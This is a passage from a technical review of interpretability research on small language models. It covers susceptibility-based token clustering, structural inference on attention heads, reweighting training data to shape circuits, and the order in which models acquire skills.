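| Average entropy of tokens in a cluster | 1.23 | 0.94 |
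| Variation explained by the strongest common pattern | 71% | 87% |

The clusters from Gaussian noise cover at most 21% of the tokens and do not separate opening from closing quotation marks. This is good evidence that the local posterior adds useful information. The result also makes the problem that Ji and colleagues describe more serious, because a sampler that reflects only the pull toward the trained weights is effectively adding Gaussian noise.

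But this control still uses the trained model to calculate the losses. As with QDG, nobody has reported how many clusters an untrained model would produce from the same text.

In their other test, the researchers used five larger Pythia models. For each model, they calculated new vectors for the same tokens, built a new graph and measured the conductance of the original 510 clusters on it. In all five, the clusters had conductance significantly below 1, while random sets of tokens stayed near 1, so the clusters are not peculiar to Pythia-14M.

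Random sets are a weak baseline, however. If tokens with the same identity tend to have similar vectors, a cluster of commas would be tighter than a random set in any model, whatever role the commas play. All the Pythia models also learned from the same text with the same tokenizer, so clusters that reflect patterns in that text should persist across the models. Gordon and colleagues interpret the persistence this way. It doesn't show that the models use the same mechanisms, or that each cluster has a single mechanism.

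Clustering the larger models from scratch gave fewer groups:

| Parameters | Components | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 32 | 510 |
| 31 million | 56 | 358 |
| 70 million | 56 | 254 |
| 160 million | 158 | 311 |
| 410 million | 410 | 241 |
| 1.4 billion | 410 | 249 |

Nearly all of these were interpretable, and most repeated patterns found in Pythia-14M. If clusters were quanta, larger models should have more of them. Gordon and colleagues suggest that the method may work less well on larger models. Sampling becomes harder, distances in high-dimensional space become noisier, and larger models may respond to so many modes that the clusters become hard to tell apart.

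Their study has no comparable evidence for other model families or training data. According to Ji and colleagues, researchers have since used learning coefficients and related susceptibility methods on models of up to 9 billion parameters, but they had no independently identified mechanisms to check the results against.

### A comparison with sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, which Marks and colleagues used to build their circuits, break down a model's internal activity into features without using the loss landscape. If those features matched the clusters, two quite different methods would have found similar structure.

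No suitable autoencoders were available for Pythia-14M, so Gordon and colleagues used features from three layers of Pythia-70M, with 32,768 features per layer. They sampled up to 30 tokens from each cluster and took 60 tokens of text around each one. A feature counted as unusually active on a sampled token if its activation was at least 0.1 and at or above the 90th percentile for the passage. A feature matched the cluster if it was unusually active on at least 80% of the sampled tokens.

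By this standard, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) had a match. The matching features were mostly active on less than 5% of tokens from other clusters. The matches are therefore unlikely to be coincidental, even with nearly 100,000 features to choose from.

Still, a cluster can match a feature just because both involve the same token. A single feature matches four of the clusters for "and", so the autoencoder doesn't confirm the distinctions between them. Another feature matches four clusters with no obvious connection, including one for the word "are" after "minutes" and one for the end of a question in a mathematics problem.

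The clusters and features agree least where agreement would be most informative, among the six clusters the researchers list to show that susceptibilities group different tokens by function. These include the verbs "will" and "must", and the variable names after a multiplication sign. Only one of the six, a cluster of exponents, has a matching feature.

The unmatched clusters may still be real. The autoencoder may split one of them across several features, each active on only some of its tokens, so that none reaches 80%. The matching feature may also be in a layer that the researchers didn't use, or Pythia-70M may handle the pattern differently from Pythia-14M. But the comparison can't distinguish these possibilities from an error in how the algorithm drew the cluster.

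### How are these clusters related to gradient clusters?

The formal link that Gordon and colleagues draw between susceptibilities and loss gradients requires a nondegenerate loss landscape. The link is easiest to see if we change the observable φ_C by replacing its average loss with the loss on another token. Baker and colleagues show that the susceptibility then measures how one token in context influences the other, in a Bayesian version of the influence methods that researchers use to trace predictions to training examples.

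Near a bowl-shaped minimum with Hessian H, the covariance between the losses on tokens *i* and *j* is approximately

g_i · H⁻¹g_j / (nβ),

where g_i and g_j are their loss gradients. If the loss curves equally in every direction, this is proportional to the dot product of the gradients, which QDG also uses after dividing each gradient by its length.

The formula fails in a degenerate landscape, because H has eigenvalues of zero and therefore no inverse. Real networks have many directions in which the loss is nearly flat. SGLD can still estimate the covariance there, because it measures how the losses change as the weights move. It can also detect effects that a gradient misses, since a large enough change to a head's weights may redirect its attention even when a tiny change has almost no effect.

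With the observable that Gordon and colleagues use, the link to gradients is weaker even when the average loss is a symmetric bowl. Suppose a component has one weight, w, the average loss is w², and the loss on a token is 3 + g·w + c·w². The local posterior treats w and −w as equally likely, and the average loss is the same at both, so the effects of g cancel. The susceptibility is then (1 − c) times the variance of w². Two tokens with g = 1 and g = −1 but the same c have identical susceptibilities, even though their gradients at w = 0 point in opposite directions. Gradients can still matter in a real model, whose loss is not a symmetric bowl, but susceptibilities also depend on how the token's loss curves.

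QDG describes tokens in much more detail than susceptibilities do. A gradient has one entry for every weight, so QDG can separate two mechanisms within the same head. A susceptibility vector has only one number per component, 32 in total, so tokens that rely on different parts of the same heads may look alike. But these vectors are short enough to compare across hundreds of thousands of tokens.

Despite these differences, both QDG and the susceptibility method found a cluster for line breaks in text with a limited line length, where the model has to predict when the line is full. Running both on the same tokens in the same model would show how much of the overlap between their clusters goes beyond tokens that share an answer.

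## Can susceptibilities tie units to parts of the network and follow them through training?

A susceptibility vector has one number for each component of the model. Gordon and colleagues used these vectors to group tokens, but researchers can also use them to find attention heads that respond to text in similar ways. Baker and colleagues group tokens and heads at the same time, using a method they call *structural inference*.

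### Pairing kinds of text with heads

Structural inference starts from a *response matrix*. Each row is a token in context or a type of text, each column is an attention head, and each entry is a susceptibility. The researchers subtract each head's average, scale all the heads to the same spread and calculate the principal components. Each component pairs a pattern over the rows with a pattern over the columns. The first component accounts for as much of the variation as any single component can, and each later one for as much as possible of what remains.

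The invented matrix below has three types of text and three heads, and leaves out the scaling step. A positive entry means the head works against the prediction, relative to its average, and a negative entry means the head supports it. Each entry is the sum of contributions from two components.

| Type of text | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated phrases | 1 = 3 − 2 | 4 = 3 + 1 | 4 = 3 + 1 |
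| Word endings | 5 = 3 + 2 | 2 = 3 − 1 | 2 = 3 − 1 |
| Word starts | −6 = −6 + 0 | −6 = −6 + 0 | −6 = −6 + 0 |

All three heads respond alike in the first component, which accounts for 93% of the variation. The second component, which accounts for only 7%, separates head A from heads B and C, and repeated phrases from word endings. Head A works against repeated phrases less than the other two do, so it may be a head that copies.

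A principal component isn't necessarily a single unit of capability. The second component here, for example, involves two types of text and all three heads. Principal components must also be at right angles to one another, a constraint that need not apply to a model's skills.

### Does the method find heads with known roles?

Baker and colleagues tested structural inference on the 3-million-parameter transformer in which Hoogland and colleagues had found five stages. The model has two layers with eight attention heads each. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets and analyzed the layers separately.

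| Component | Share of variation (first layer, second layer) | Main contrast in the text | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.3%, 99.1% | Word endings, repeated sequences and closing brackets against word starts and spaces | All respond alike |
| 2 | 1.8%, 0.4% | Word endings against repeated sequences | The induction circuit against the rest |
| 3 | 0.7%, 0.1% | Closing brackets against a mixture of other text | Five heads, three with a known role in matching brackets |

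The roles of the heads came from earlier work on the same model by Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024). They had found that two heads in the second layer were induction heads. The other six were "multigram" heads, whose removal mainly harmed the prediction of common token sequences, including sequences with gaps. In the first layer, two previous-token heads and one head that attends to the current token worked with the induction heads. These three heads and the two induction heads had the same sign in the second principal component, and the other 11 heads had the opposite sign.

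This match is unlikely to be a coincidence. There are 127 ways to divide eight heads into two groups, so a random division would produce this match in both layers about once in 16,000 tries. The method also picked out the induction circuit in three more models trained from different seeds. However, the standard description of an induction circuit doesn't include a current-token head, and by that description the method put one extra head in the group.

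Baker and colleagues also analyzed whole datasets at 29 checkpoints, and this second analysis again separated the induction heads from the multigram heads. That makes the result more robust, but it isn't independent confirmation, because a dataset's susceptibility is an average of its tokens' susceptibilities.

The susceptibilities depend on context as well as on which token comes next. In scientific papers, one head has mostly positive susceptibilities for "to" in ordinary English and negative ones for "to" in the typesetting command for an arrow.

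The calculation doesn't use labels, but Baker and colleagues used them to interpret each component. They counted how many of its most extreme tokens fit six patterns they had defined beforehand, including word endings and repeated sequences. A component that reflected a skill outside that list would have been hard to recognize.

### How the responses change during training

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang and colleagues followed the same model's susceptibilities through training, using 260,000 tokens and all 16 heads together. They plotted the results at four checkpoints, each close to the end of a stage.

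| Step | End of stage | State of the susceptibilities |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | LM1 | Different kinds of token are mostly mixed together |
| 9,000 | LM3 | Word starts and word endings have moved apart, and some spacing tokens form a separate group |
| 17,500 | LM4 | Repeated sequences have separated from word endings |
| 49,900 | LM5 | The separation remains, and the spacing group has joined the other tokens at both ends |

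The heads' average response to repeated sequences was small and negative until about step 2,000. It then rose slowly at first, and began rising rapidly sometime before step 10,000. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the second component's share of the variation among repeated-sequence tokens grew from 2.3% to 6.4%.

Other measures of the same circuit differ on how sudden the change was. The tests for induction heads and in-context learning changed mostly during LM4. The exchange of information between the circuit's two layers grew from around step 2,000 and sped up sharply near step 8,500. The susceptibilities similarly rose gradually for a long time before rising faster.

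The evidence fits gradual separation at least as well as abrupt separation. The four pictures are thousands of training steps apart, so a change that looks sudden from one to the next could have taken most of a stage. A gradual start doesn't rule out an abrupt gain, though, since the two-weight network also improves slowly before it speeds up.

### An unexpected structure for spaces

Wang and colleagues used UMAP, a program designed to keep near neighbors together, to reduce each token's 16 susceptibilities to three coordinates. The published pictures are flat views of the resulting map. The tokens form a long, thin body, and one group of spaces, tabs and newlines sticks out of it like a fin.

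The tokens in this "spacing fin" follow other spacing tokens, and those farther out tend to follow longer runs of spacing. Nobody had reported this structure in the model before. Wang and colleagues infer that the model has learned to count spaces, perhaps using many heads, but they have no explanation of how. The heads may instead respond differently after a long run of spaces because another space is so likely, which wouldn't require the model to keep a count.

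UMAP can show which tokens have similar susceptibilities, but it doesn't reliably preserve long distances or differences in density. It can also create false groups if it considers too few neighbors. Wang and colleagues varied the number of neighbors from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed any feature that didn't appear every time. The fin always appeared, but it isn't visible in a plot of the first three principal components. It therefore depends on the remaining ones, which together account for less than 2% of the variation.

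Besides the picture, Wang and colleagues have numerical evidence for the dependence on earlier spaces. They averaged each head's susceptibilities for spacing tokens and found that the averages change with the number of spacing tokens that come before.

How the fin attaches to the body is harder to interpret. One end had joined by step 17,500, and the other joined sometime during LM5, the long final stage in which Hoogland and colleagues had found no significant change. The second attachment may be a sign of learning in that stage, but UMAP could also distort how two groups connect.

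All four seeds produced a similar overall arrangement, including a fin. The fin broke away from the body during training in only two of them, so models can develop similar structures in different ways. The fin may depend on the tokenizer, which has only 5,000 tokens and often treats a space as a separate token.

### Changing the data to change the circuit

If the response matrix captures how data shapes a model, researchers should be able to use it in reverse and choose data that produces a particular change. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) write this as

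dμ = χ·dh, so dh = χ⁺·dμ.

Here dh is a small change in the data, and dμ is the resulting change in the heads' observables. χ is the response matrix, with one row per head. Its pseudo-inverse, χ⁺, gives the smallest change in the data that produces the desired response, or the closest achievable response if the model can't respond exactly as desired.

Suppose a small share of the data changes from word endings to repeated phrases. In the invented matrix, head A's response is then proportional to 1 − 5, or −4, and the responses of B and C are each proportional to 4 − 2, or 2. The common response cancels out, leaving only the contrast between A and the other two. No mixture of these three types of text can affect B without affecting C, because the two heads have identical columns.

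Wang and Murfet retrained the 3-million-parameter architecture with different loss weights on the tokens at the repeated-sequence end of the second component. They multiplied the loss on the most extreme of these tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4, used intermediate weights for less extreme ones, and trained four models at each setting.

| Weight on selected tokens | Effect on induction heads | Second component's share of variation (one model each) |
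|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none formed | 0.98% |
| 1 | Usually one formed, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | Formed earlier | 2.88% |
| 4 | Formed earlier, often three of them | 2.16% |

At a weight of 0, the heads' susceptibilities to repeated sequences were about a tenth of their normal size. The standard attention tests for induction heads, which don't use susceptibilities, confirmed the effect. The last column is a less reliable guide to the circuit's strength, since it was lower at a weight of 4 than at a weight of 1.

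Setting the weight to 0 also somewhat changed the responses to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets. On the original data, the model with unchanged weights had the lowest loss and the one with a weight of 0 had the highest, so speeding up the induction circuit didn't make the model better at predicting text overall.

This is causal evidence that the selected tokens drive the formation of induction heads, but weaker evidence that susceptibilities are needed to find those tokens. A simple text search for repeated pairs might have found many of them, and Wang and Murfet report no comparison with such a search or with an equal number of randomly chosen tokens. Calculating the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the original model.

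They also tested the spacing fin by editing the training data. When they replaced runs of spaces with single spaces and retrained the model, the fin's tokens spread out along the body. They measured this on the original text, so the difference must come from the missing runs in the training data. In another experiment, they lengthened many closing curly brackets into runs of up to 50, and a fin for brackets appeared. But they measured that model on the edited text and didn't show the original model on the same text, so it isn't clear how much of the new fin came from training.

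### Steering a model between two solutions

Wang and Murfet's other main experiment tested whether data can determine how a model solves a task. Small transformers had to decide whether a string of parentheses was correctly nested. For example, "(())" is correct, while "))((" is not, even though it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The training data left out every incorrect string with equal numbers of each. A model could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting the opening and closing parentheses.

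The omitted strings show which rule a model learned. A model that checks nesting rejects them and scores close to 1, while one that counts accepts them and scores close to 0.

Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so Bayesian theory predicts a preference for the one with the lower local learning coefficient (LLC). Wang and Murfet looked for training strings that would raise the LLC of one rule more than that of the other. They measured the susceptibilities of 1,024 strings in three models that checked nesting and three that mostly or entirely counted. Two kinds of string stood out:

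- "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. The theory predicts that adding more of them favors counting.
- "Almost equal" strings have two more parentheses of one type than of the other, in a particular kind of arrangement. Adding more of them should favor nesting.

Both rules reject all of these strings, so the labels don't favor either rule. Wang and Murfet replaced some of the other incorrect strings with copies of one kind or the other and trained 100 models on each dataset.

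| Training data | Average score on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

Both changes were in the predicted direction. The first was nearly total, with all 100 models learning to count. The second was smaller, at 0.19. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large between two groups of 100 independent models, but these runs were not fully independent, since each group combined 10 seeds with 10 data orders. Both datasets contain many repeated near-misses, so repetition alone can't explain why the scores moved in opposite directions.

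The predicted mechanism held in only one case. When Wang and Murfet recalculated the LLC of 15 existing models, the "almost nested" data had the intended effect: it raised the LLC of models that check nesting and hardly changed that of models that count. The "almost equal" data was supposed to raise the LLC of counting, but it lowered the LLC of both rules, and lowered that of nesting more. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes to the data may have been too large for the theory, which describes very small changes. The "almost nested" dataset, for example, replaced more than a third of the incorrect strings.

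Both experiments go beyond correlation because changing the data changed what the models learned. But the researchers changed the data, not the heads. Their results show what text a circuit needs in order to form, and leave open whether the circuit is a single unit or whether a model acquires it in one step.

### What remains untested in larger models

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) describes the only large-scale use of patterning so far, on a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores answers according to human preferences. Such models often favor long or heavily formatted answers. The researchers targeted losses on parts of a benchmark rather than circuits, using these losses in place of the heads' observables. They then reweighted the training data to make the model rely less on style.

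Over five seeds, accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on questions where the worse answer had the more elaborate style and fell by 14.0 points on questions where the better answer did. This trade-off was intended, and overall accuracy barely changed. The same data weights also reduced the bias toward elaborate style in models of 2 and 27 billion parameters. Susceptibilities can therefore guide changes to a large model's behavior, but the experiment didn't identify which heads changed or what they do.

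Ji and colleagues tested more directly whether the loss landscape reveals a mechanism in a larger model, though they didn't use susceptibilities. They identified a bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B by intervening on its components. Then, at all 154 checkpoints, they measured how sharply the model's predictions change when the weights of each of its 144 components vary.

Changes in this sensitivity correlated with changes in how much the components mattered for the task, with a median correlation of 0.51 after adjusting for other factors. Most of the relationship was a trend shared across the whole model, so we can infer little from it about which component was developing. The model also learned the task gradually and incompletely, and by the end of training it chose the right closing bracket 59.5% of the time.

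Baker and colleagues don't expect principal components alone to reveal interesting structure in larger models, which respond to more complicated patterns. They also spent about $5,000 to measure every head of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model at just one checkpoint. Covering 29 checkpoints, as they did for the small model, would cost about $145,000 at that rate.

A stronger test would start with a circuit in a larger model that researchers had already confirmed by disabling the circuit's parts. They would check whether structural inference finds the same heads, then reweight the matching data and retrain the model. Comparing the result with that of reweighting randomly chosen tokens by the same amount would show whether the method can target that circuit.

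## What decides the order of acquisition, and does it repeat across models?

Reweighting the training data can speed up a circuit's formation or prevent it, so the data influences when a model acquires the circuit. Some skills also build on others, as an induction head does on a previous-token head, so a model might learn a common skill late because it has to learn something else first. The quantization model leaves this out, because in it frequency alone decides the order and no quantum depends on another.

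### Demand and conditional complexity

*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) combines frequency and dependence in one formula. It keeps the assumption that a model acquires each quantum all at once, but allows quanta to build on one another.

The derivation uses the same dot product that explains why QDG compares gradients. If g is the loss gradient averaged over the training data, a small step of size η lowers the loss on an example with gradient g_x by about η·(g_x · g). The loss on an example therefore falls fastest when many other examples move the weights in the same direction.

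Now suppose the model lacks a certain quantum and could build it by moving its weights along a direction v, a vector of length 1. Three quantities determine how long this takes:

- The *demand*, p, is the share of examples that need the quantum.
- The slope, s, is how steeply the loss on those examples falls along v, on average.
- The distance, d, is how far the weights must move along v before the quantum works reliably.

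If all other examples have no net effect along v, each step moves the weights a distance of η·p·s in that direction. The number of steps is therefore

T = d/(η·p·s) = κ/(η·p), where κ = d/s.

Minniti and colleagues call κ the *conditional complexity* and p/κ the *priority* of the quantum. The complexity is conditional because the distance and slope depend on what the model has already learned. In their example, learning to compute x⁸ directly may be hard, but a network that can already square a number only has to do so three times.

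The invented case below has two quanta, A and B. It sets η to 1 and assumes that examples of B provide no signal for learning A.

| Quantum | Share of examples | Conditional complexity | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 200 | 2,000 |
| B, if the model lacks A | 20% | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| B, if the model has A | 20% | 200 | 1,000 |

The model learns A first, by step 2,000, although B is twice as common and would come first if only frequency mattered. It learns B by step 3,000 if earlier progress on B doesn't count. If B's share of the examples rises to 60%, learning B without A takes 1,667 steps, so B comes first.

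The formula is close to a definition, since it divides a distance by a speed, so it makes testable predictions only if researchers can measure the conditional complexity without using the learning time. It also treats the slope as constant until the quantum is complete, whereas in the two-weight network the slope starts near zero and then grows. Finally, the derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but researchers usually train language models with optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight and could weaken the effect of frequency.

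### Testing the order on parity tasks

Minniti and colleagues first tested the effect of frequency on 64 parity tasks of similar difficulty. In each task, the network had to compute the parity of a different pair of bits, and the most common task was 64 times as frequent as the rarest. A network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons learned all of them within 13,700 steps. The loss on individual tasks fell sharply, but the average loss fell over an interval 22.6 times as wide as the median task's.

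More frequent tasks tended to be learned sooner. The rank correlation between a task's frequency and its learning time was −0.80, where −1 would mean that more frequent tasks were always learned sooner and about 0 would mean that the two were unrelated. The correlation was −0.77 and −0.71 in two runs with different starting weights, and −0.71 and −0.63 when the researchers assigned the frequencies to different tasks. Frequency clearly influences the order in this setting, but tasks that look equally difficult still differ in ways that frequency doesn't capture.

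To make some tasks depend on others, they arranged the tasks in a hierarchy called *hierarchical sparse parity*. The answer to a child task is the NAND of its own parity and its parent task's answer, which is 0 only if both are 1. The network receives the bits, a label for the task and the correct answer, but is not told which tasks are related. The table shows the results for a two-level hierarchy as child tasks became more common, with counts combined across three runs.

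| Frequency of child tasks relative to parent tasks | Children learned before their parents |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0 of 96 |
| 2 times | 7 of 96 |
| 5 times | 73 of 96 |

The formula predicts the switch from parent-first to child-first order. The switch shows that the same set of tasks has no fixed order, and that a model doesn't have to learn the parent before the child.

The parent-first result is weaker evidence of dependence. A parent task at the top of the hierarchy involves two bits and its child involves three or four, so the child would probably take longer even if the network learned it from scratch.

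In a separate hierarchy of 60 tasks with more levels, learning time was almost inversely proportional to frequency, with an exponent of 0.98, compared with 0.81 in Michaud and colleagues' parity experiment. After accounting for frequency, each extra level added about 14% to the learning time. Minniti and colleagues interpret this as a mild slowdown from depth and say it doesn't prove that the network reuses its answers to parent tasks.

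### A loss that falls in two steps

If a task needs two quanta, the loss should fall once for each. For NAND, the loss levels can be calculated in advance. With two independent random inputs, the output is 1 three-quarters of the time, so a network that uses neither input can reach an average loss of 0.81 bits at best. A network that uses one input can predict the output with certainty when that input is 0, which is half the time. When the input is 1, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the loss is 1 bit, so the average loss is 0.5 bits. A network that uses both inputs can reach a loss of zero.

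Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 32 such tasks. Each task combines a single bit that no other task uses with a three-bit parity that it shares with seven others. In the task they highlight, the network learned the single bit by step 750. The loss then stayed near 0.5 bits for over 10,000 steps before falling close to zero.

The network learned the shared parity second, although demand alone would have put it first, because eight tasks need it. Presumably it came later because a three-bit parity is much harder to learn than a single bit. Even in this simple case, when the network learned the shared parity depends on the measure. The network first answered every test case correctly at step 11,400, but the researchers' measure of the shared parity didn't cross its threshold until step 12,550.

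This result comes from one task in one run. Minniti and colleagues also note that the pattern doesn't prove the network computes the two parts separately.

### Recovering units from a model that names numbers

In parity tasks, the researchers define the units. Minniti and colleagues also looked for units they had not defined, in a transformer that turns digits into words, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six". The model has three layers and about 29,000 parameters, and it learned from 300 numbers of up to six digits.

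The method has three steps:

1. For each predicted word, estimate how much each layer helped to lower the loss during each interval between checkpoints. The estimate is the dot product of the word's loss gradient and the average training gradient, multiplied by the total of the step sizes in the interval.
2. Find a group of predictions that improved on a similar schedule in that layer, and subtract the group's shared curve from the data.
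3. Repeat until another group would explain less than 3% of the layer's original variation.

The method uses loss gradients, as QDG does, and follows them through training, as POLCA does. A prediction can belong to several groups. The method found 13 groups, which Minniti and colleagues treat as candidate quanta. Three made nearly all their progress in the first interval, and the others made theirs at different times between about steps 250 and 1,500.

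On held-out predictions, the groups explained 45% to 53% of the variation, depending on the layer. A decomposition with the same number of components that allowed partial membership and negative contributions explained 75% to 79%. Requiring each prediction to be fully in or out of a group therefore leaves out much of what changed during training.

Minniti and colleagues then built a second network, the *Q-model*, around the 13 groups and trained it to imitate the transformer's internal updates at 200 checkpoints. The Q-model has 36% as many parameters as the transformer and predicted the same next word in 84.7% of cases. The table gives both networks' accuracy on 300 held-out examples.

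| Measure | Transformer | Q-model |
|---|---|---|
| Next word correct, given the correct preceding words | 93.1% | 86.3% |
| Whole name correct | 70.3% | 45.7% |

The gap is much wider for whole names because one wrong word makes the name wrong. The Q-model preserves much of the transformer's word-by-word behavior, but it isn't a reliable substitute. And because it was trained separately, disabling one of its parts doesn't show what the corresponding part of the transformer does.

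Simple descriptions, such as whether a number has a hundreds digit, fit some of the groups well. On new examples, 6 of the 13 reached at least 0.7 on a score that combines precision and recall. The researchers found no clear component for zeros inside a number, as in 3,002, where the transformer made its largest errors.

To test the predicted order, they used a finer division into 22 groups. As a rough measure of complexity, they counted how many parts of the MLP layers carried a group's updates. Groups with a higher ratio of demand to this measure tended to be learned earlier (the rank correlation between the ratio and learning time was −0.77). This agrees with the formula, but all 22 groups come from a single training run, and nobody has yet shown that another seed would produce the same groups.

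In another experiment, Minniti and colleagues wrote a program for naming numbers and divided it into 20 units. They trained a Q-model with this structure, then used its internal activity as an extra training target for an ordinary transformer. The transformer's accuracy on whole names rose from 84.9% to 94.7%. Knowing a good set of units can therefore help training, but the researchers chose these units themselves, and a transformer may learn different ones on its own.

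### Do different language models learn skills in the same order?

Liu and colleagues tested full-size language models for skills that people can name. Of their 91 tasks, 53 are simple, such as copying a string, forming a plural or naming a country's capital. The other 38 are composite tasks that chain simple operations, as in turning "run" into "RUNNING".

The researchers tested models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, over up to the first trillion tokens of training. For each model, they ordered the tasks by the first checkpoint at which accuracy exceeded 80%, then compared the orders for every pair of models. Across the 45 pairs, the rank correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93.

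Models learned copying and simple questions about pronouns first, then changes between uppercase and lowercase, word forms such as plurals, translation, and finally a long tail of harder tasks. The order was similar even in models with quite different training data. The correlation in order was 0.87 between Amber, which learned mainly from natural language, and Crystal, which learned from more code.

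Some of this agreement may come from which tasks the models learned at all. Liu and colleagues put all the tasks a model never learned in a single group at the end of its order. If two models failed the same half of the tasks and learned the other half in unrelated orders, their rank correlation would still be about 0.86. The reported correlations therefore don't show how much the models agree on order alone.

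### Why the agreement depends on the threshold

Liu and colleagues also tried relative thresholds, counting a task as acquired once a model reached 50% or 80% of its own best score on it. The mean correlation fell to 0.53 and 0.50, respectively.

They suggest that relative thresholds give weak models misleading acquisition dates. Suppose a small model's translation accuracy peaks at 4% and a large model's peaks at 90%. With a relative threshold of 50%, each model counts as having learned to translate when it reaches half its own peak, which is 45% for the large model but only 2% for the small one. The small model could reach 2% by luck at an early checkpoint. With a fixed threshold of 80%, it would more sensibly count as never having learned to translate.

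Relative thresholds also split up the group of unlearned tasks, because a model with any success on a task eventually reaches half of its own best score. If shared failures had inflated the original correlation, splitting up this group would lower the correlation too. The drop therefore doesn't show which explanation is right.

Models from the same family could still agree closely. With the 50% relative threshold, three Pythia models correlated with one another at 0.75 to 0.87, but Pythia-1.4B and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model correlated at only 0.09. This suggests that models share an order of acquisition beyond their shared failures, at least when they have the same training data and architecture.

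Checkpoint spacing limits how precisely researchers can determine the order of acquisition. Liu and colleagues report a spacing of roughly 20 billion tokens, or about 10,000 steps at Pythia's batch size. They also report using about 20 checkpoints per model, so the gaps in a trillion-token run may be closer to 50 billion tokens. The induction-head transition that Olsson and colleagues observed could start and finish before the second checkpoint. Checkpoints this far apart can show that copying comes before translation, but they can't separate skills learned a few thousand steps apart.

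### Do composite skills come after their parts?

In 54 of 76 cases (71%), a composite task emerged no earlier than its two component tasks. In 19 cases it emerged before one component (a weak inversion), and in 3 it emerged before both (a strong inversion). If the three tasks emerged in random order, the composite would come last a third of the time, so 71% is well above chance.

However, ties count as following the expected order, and checkpoints so far apart probably produce many ties. Composite tasks that the model never learned also count as following it. About a dozen of the composite tasks involve spelling a word backwards, and accuracy on these usually stayed at zero throughout training.

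The scoring can also produce the expected order. If a model gets each of two operations right 85% of the time, with independent errors, it gets the composite right only 72% of the time. Both components pass the 80% threshold and the composite does not, even if the model learned to combine the operations as soon as it learned them. The order is good evidence that success on the composite requires success on its parts, but not that learning the parts makes the composite easier to learn.

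All three strong inversions involve the first-letter task. The published example of that task uses a sentence as input, while the composite tasks use single words or country names. The composite may therefore come first because its version of the skill is easier.

### Predicting a learning curve from internal activity

Liu and colleagues also asked whether a model learns two tasks on similar schedules if it represents them similarly. For each task, they computed a vector by averaging the model's internal activity at the last token of the prompt, over the prompts it answered correctly. They then predicted each composite task's accuracy curve from the curves of the other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar vectors.

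The predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation in accuracy over training, depending on the model. The average error was between 7 and 20 percentage points. When the researchers used only simple tasks as predictors, the error increased by 13.5 points on average. Composite tasks therefore seem to share a delay that their components lack, which might be the time needed to learn how to chain operations.

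These are reconstructions of past training more than forecasts. The method needs correct answers to calculate a task's vector, so it can't be used on a task that no available model can do. The measure of variation is a squared correlation, so a predicted curve with the right shape but half the right height would score perfectly. Since most accuracy curves rise, even predictions from unrelated tasks may score fairly well. Liu and colleagues don't report how well the average curve of all the other tasks would score, which would be a useful baseline.

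### When one skill follows another

The fact that a model learns one skill right after another is also weak evidence that the second depends on the first. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a *domino effect* in parity tasks, where a network starts to learn one skill just as it finishes another. They say this can arise either because the second skill depends on the first or because the first is more common.

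To illustrate the second cause, suppose two unrelated skills account for 90% and 10% of the examples, their gradients are at right angles and equally long, and every training step has the same total length. While the network is learning the common skill, only about 11% of each step's length goes toward the rare one. Once the common skill is learned and its gradient disappears, the whole step goes toward the rare skill, which suddenly develops nine times as fast. An observer might wrongly conclude that the first skill made the second possible.

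Skill-It (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter definition of dependence. As Liu and colleagues explain, it represents skills as a graph in which an arrow from skill A to skill B means that training on A's data reduces the amount of data needed to learn B. If B takes 10 million tokens by itself and 6 million after training on A, then A helps with B but isn't essential. Establishing an arrow requires changing the training data, so it is better evidence of dependence than the order in which skills appear. But Skill-It defines each skill by a group of training examples and focuses on training after the main run, so its arrows may not match dependencies between the units that a model acquires from ordinary text.

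### What changes with the random seed?

If two quanta have the same priority, the formula doesn't determine which one the model learns first. Baherwani and colleagues studied a case close to this by training a one-layer transformer to read 16 random bits and produce 16 more, each the parity of three of the input bits. The output bits are equally common and depend on equally many inputs. The model learned them in sudden jumps, and both the order and the timing of the jumps changed with the seed.

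Most of the delay came from finding the right bits to attend to. When the researchers biased the attention heads toward the correct bits, the model learned the task smoothly and almost immediately. In a second task, each output depended on three neighboring cells in an earlier part of the sequence. Longer sequences lengthened the initial plateau, but with the attention bias it lasted only about 100 steps at every length. The search for an attention pattern is therefore one source of complexity, and how long it takes depends partly on chance.

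In the Pythia models, the point in training at which predictions improved varied between seeds and between examples of the same copying task within one model. In the 410-million-parameter models, the attention heads that mattered most for one example overlapped with those for another nearly five times as much as expected by chance. The same heads can thus contribute to predictions that improve at different times, which makes it harder to say when a model acquired a skill.

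*PolyPythias* (2025), by contrast, added 45 training runs with new seeds to the Pythia family and found that training is largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. It compared performance on standard tests, internal representations and changes in the weights. The two results are compatible, because broad measures can change in similar ways in every run while a particular ability appears at different times.

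For some skills, the random seed determines whether the model succeeds at all. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained 200 models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. As model size increased, the most common score jumped from low to high, but the share of models with more than 20% accuracy rose much more gradually.

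Suppose successful models score 80% and the others score zero. If 10%, 40%, 60% and 90% of models succeed at four increasing sizes, the average score rises steadily from 8% to 72%. The median score jumps from zero to 80% between the second and third sizes, even though the chance of success rises by only 20 percentage points.

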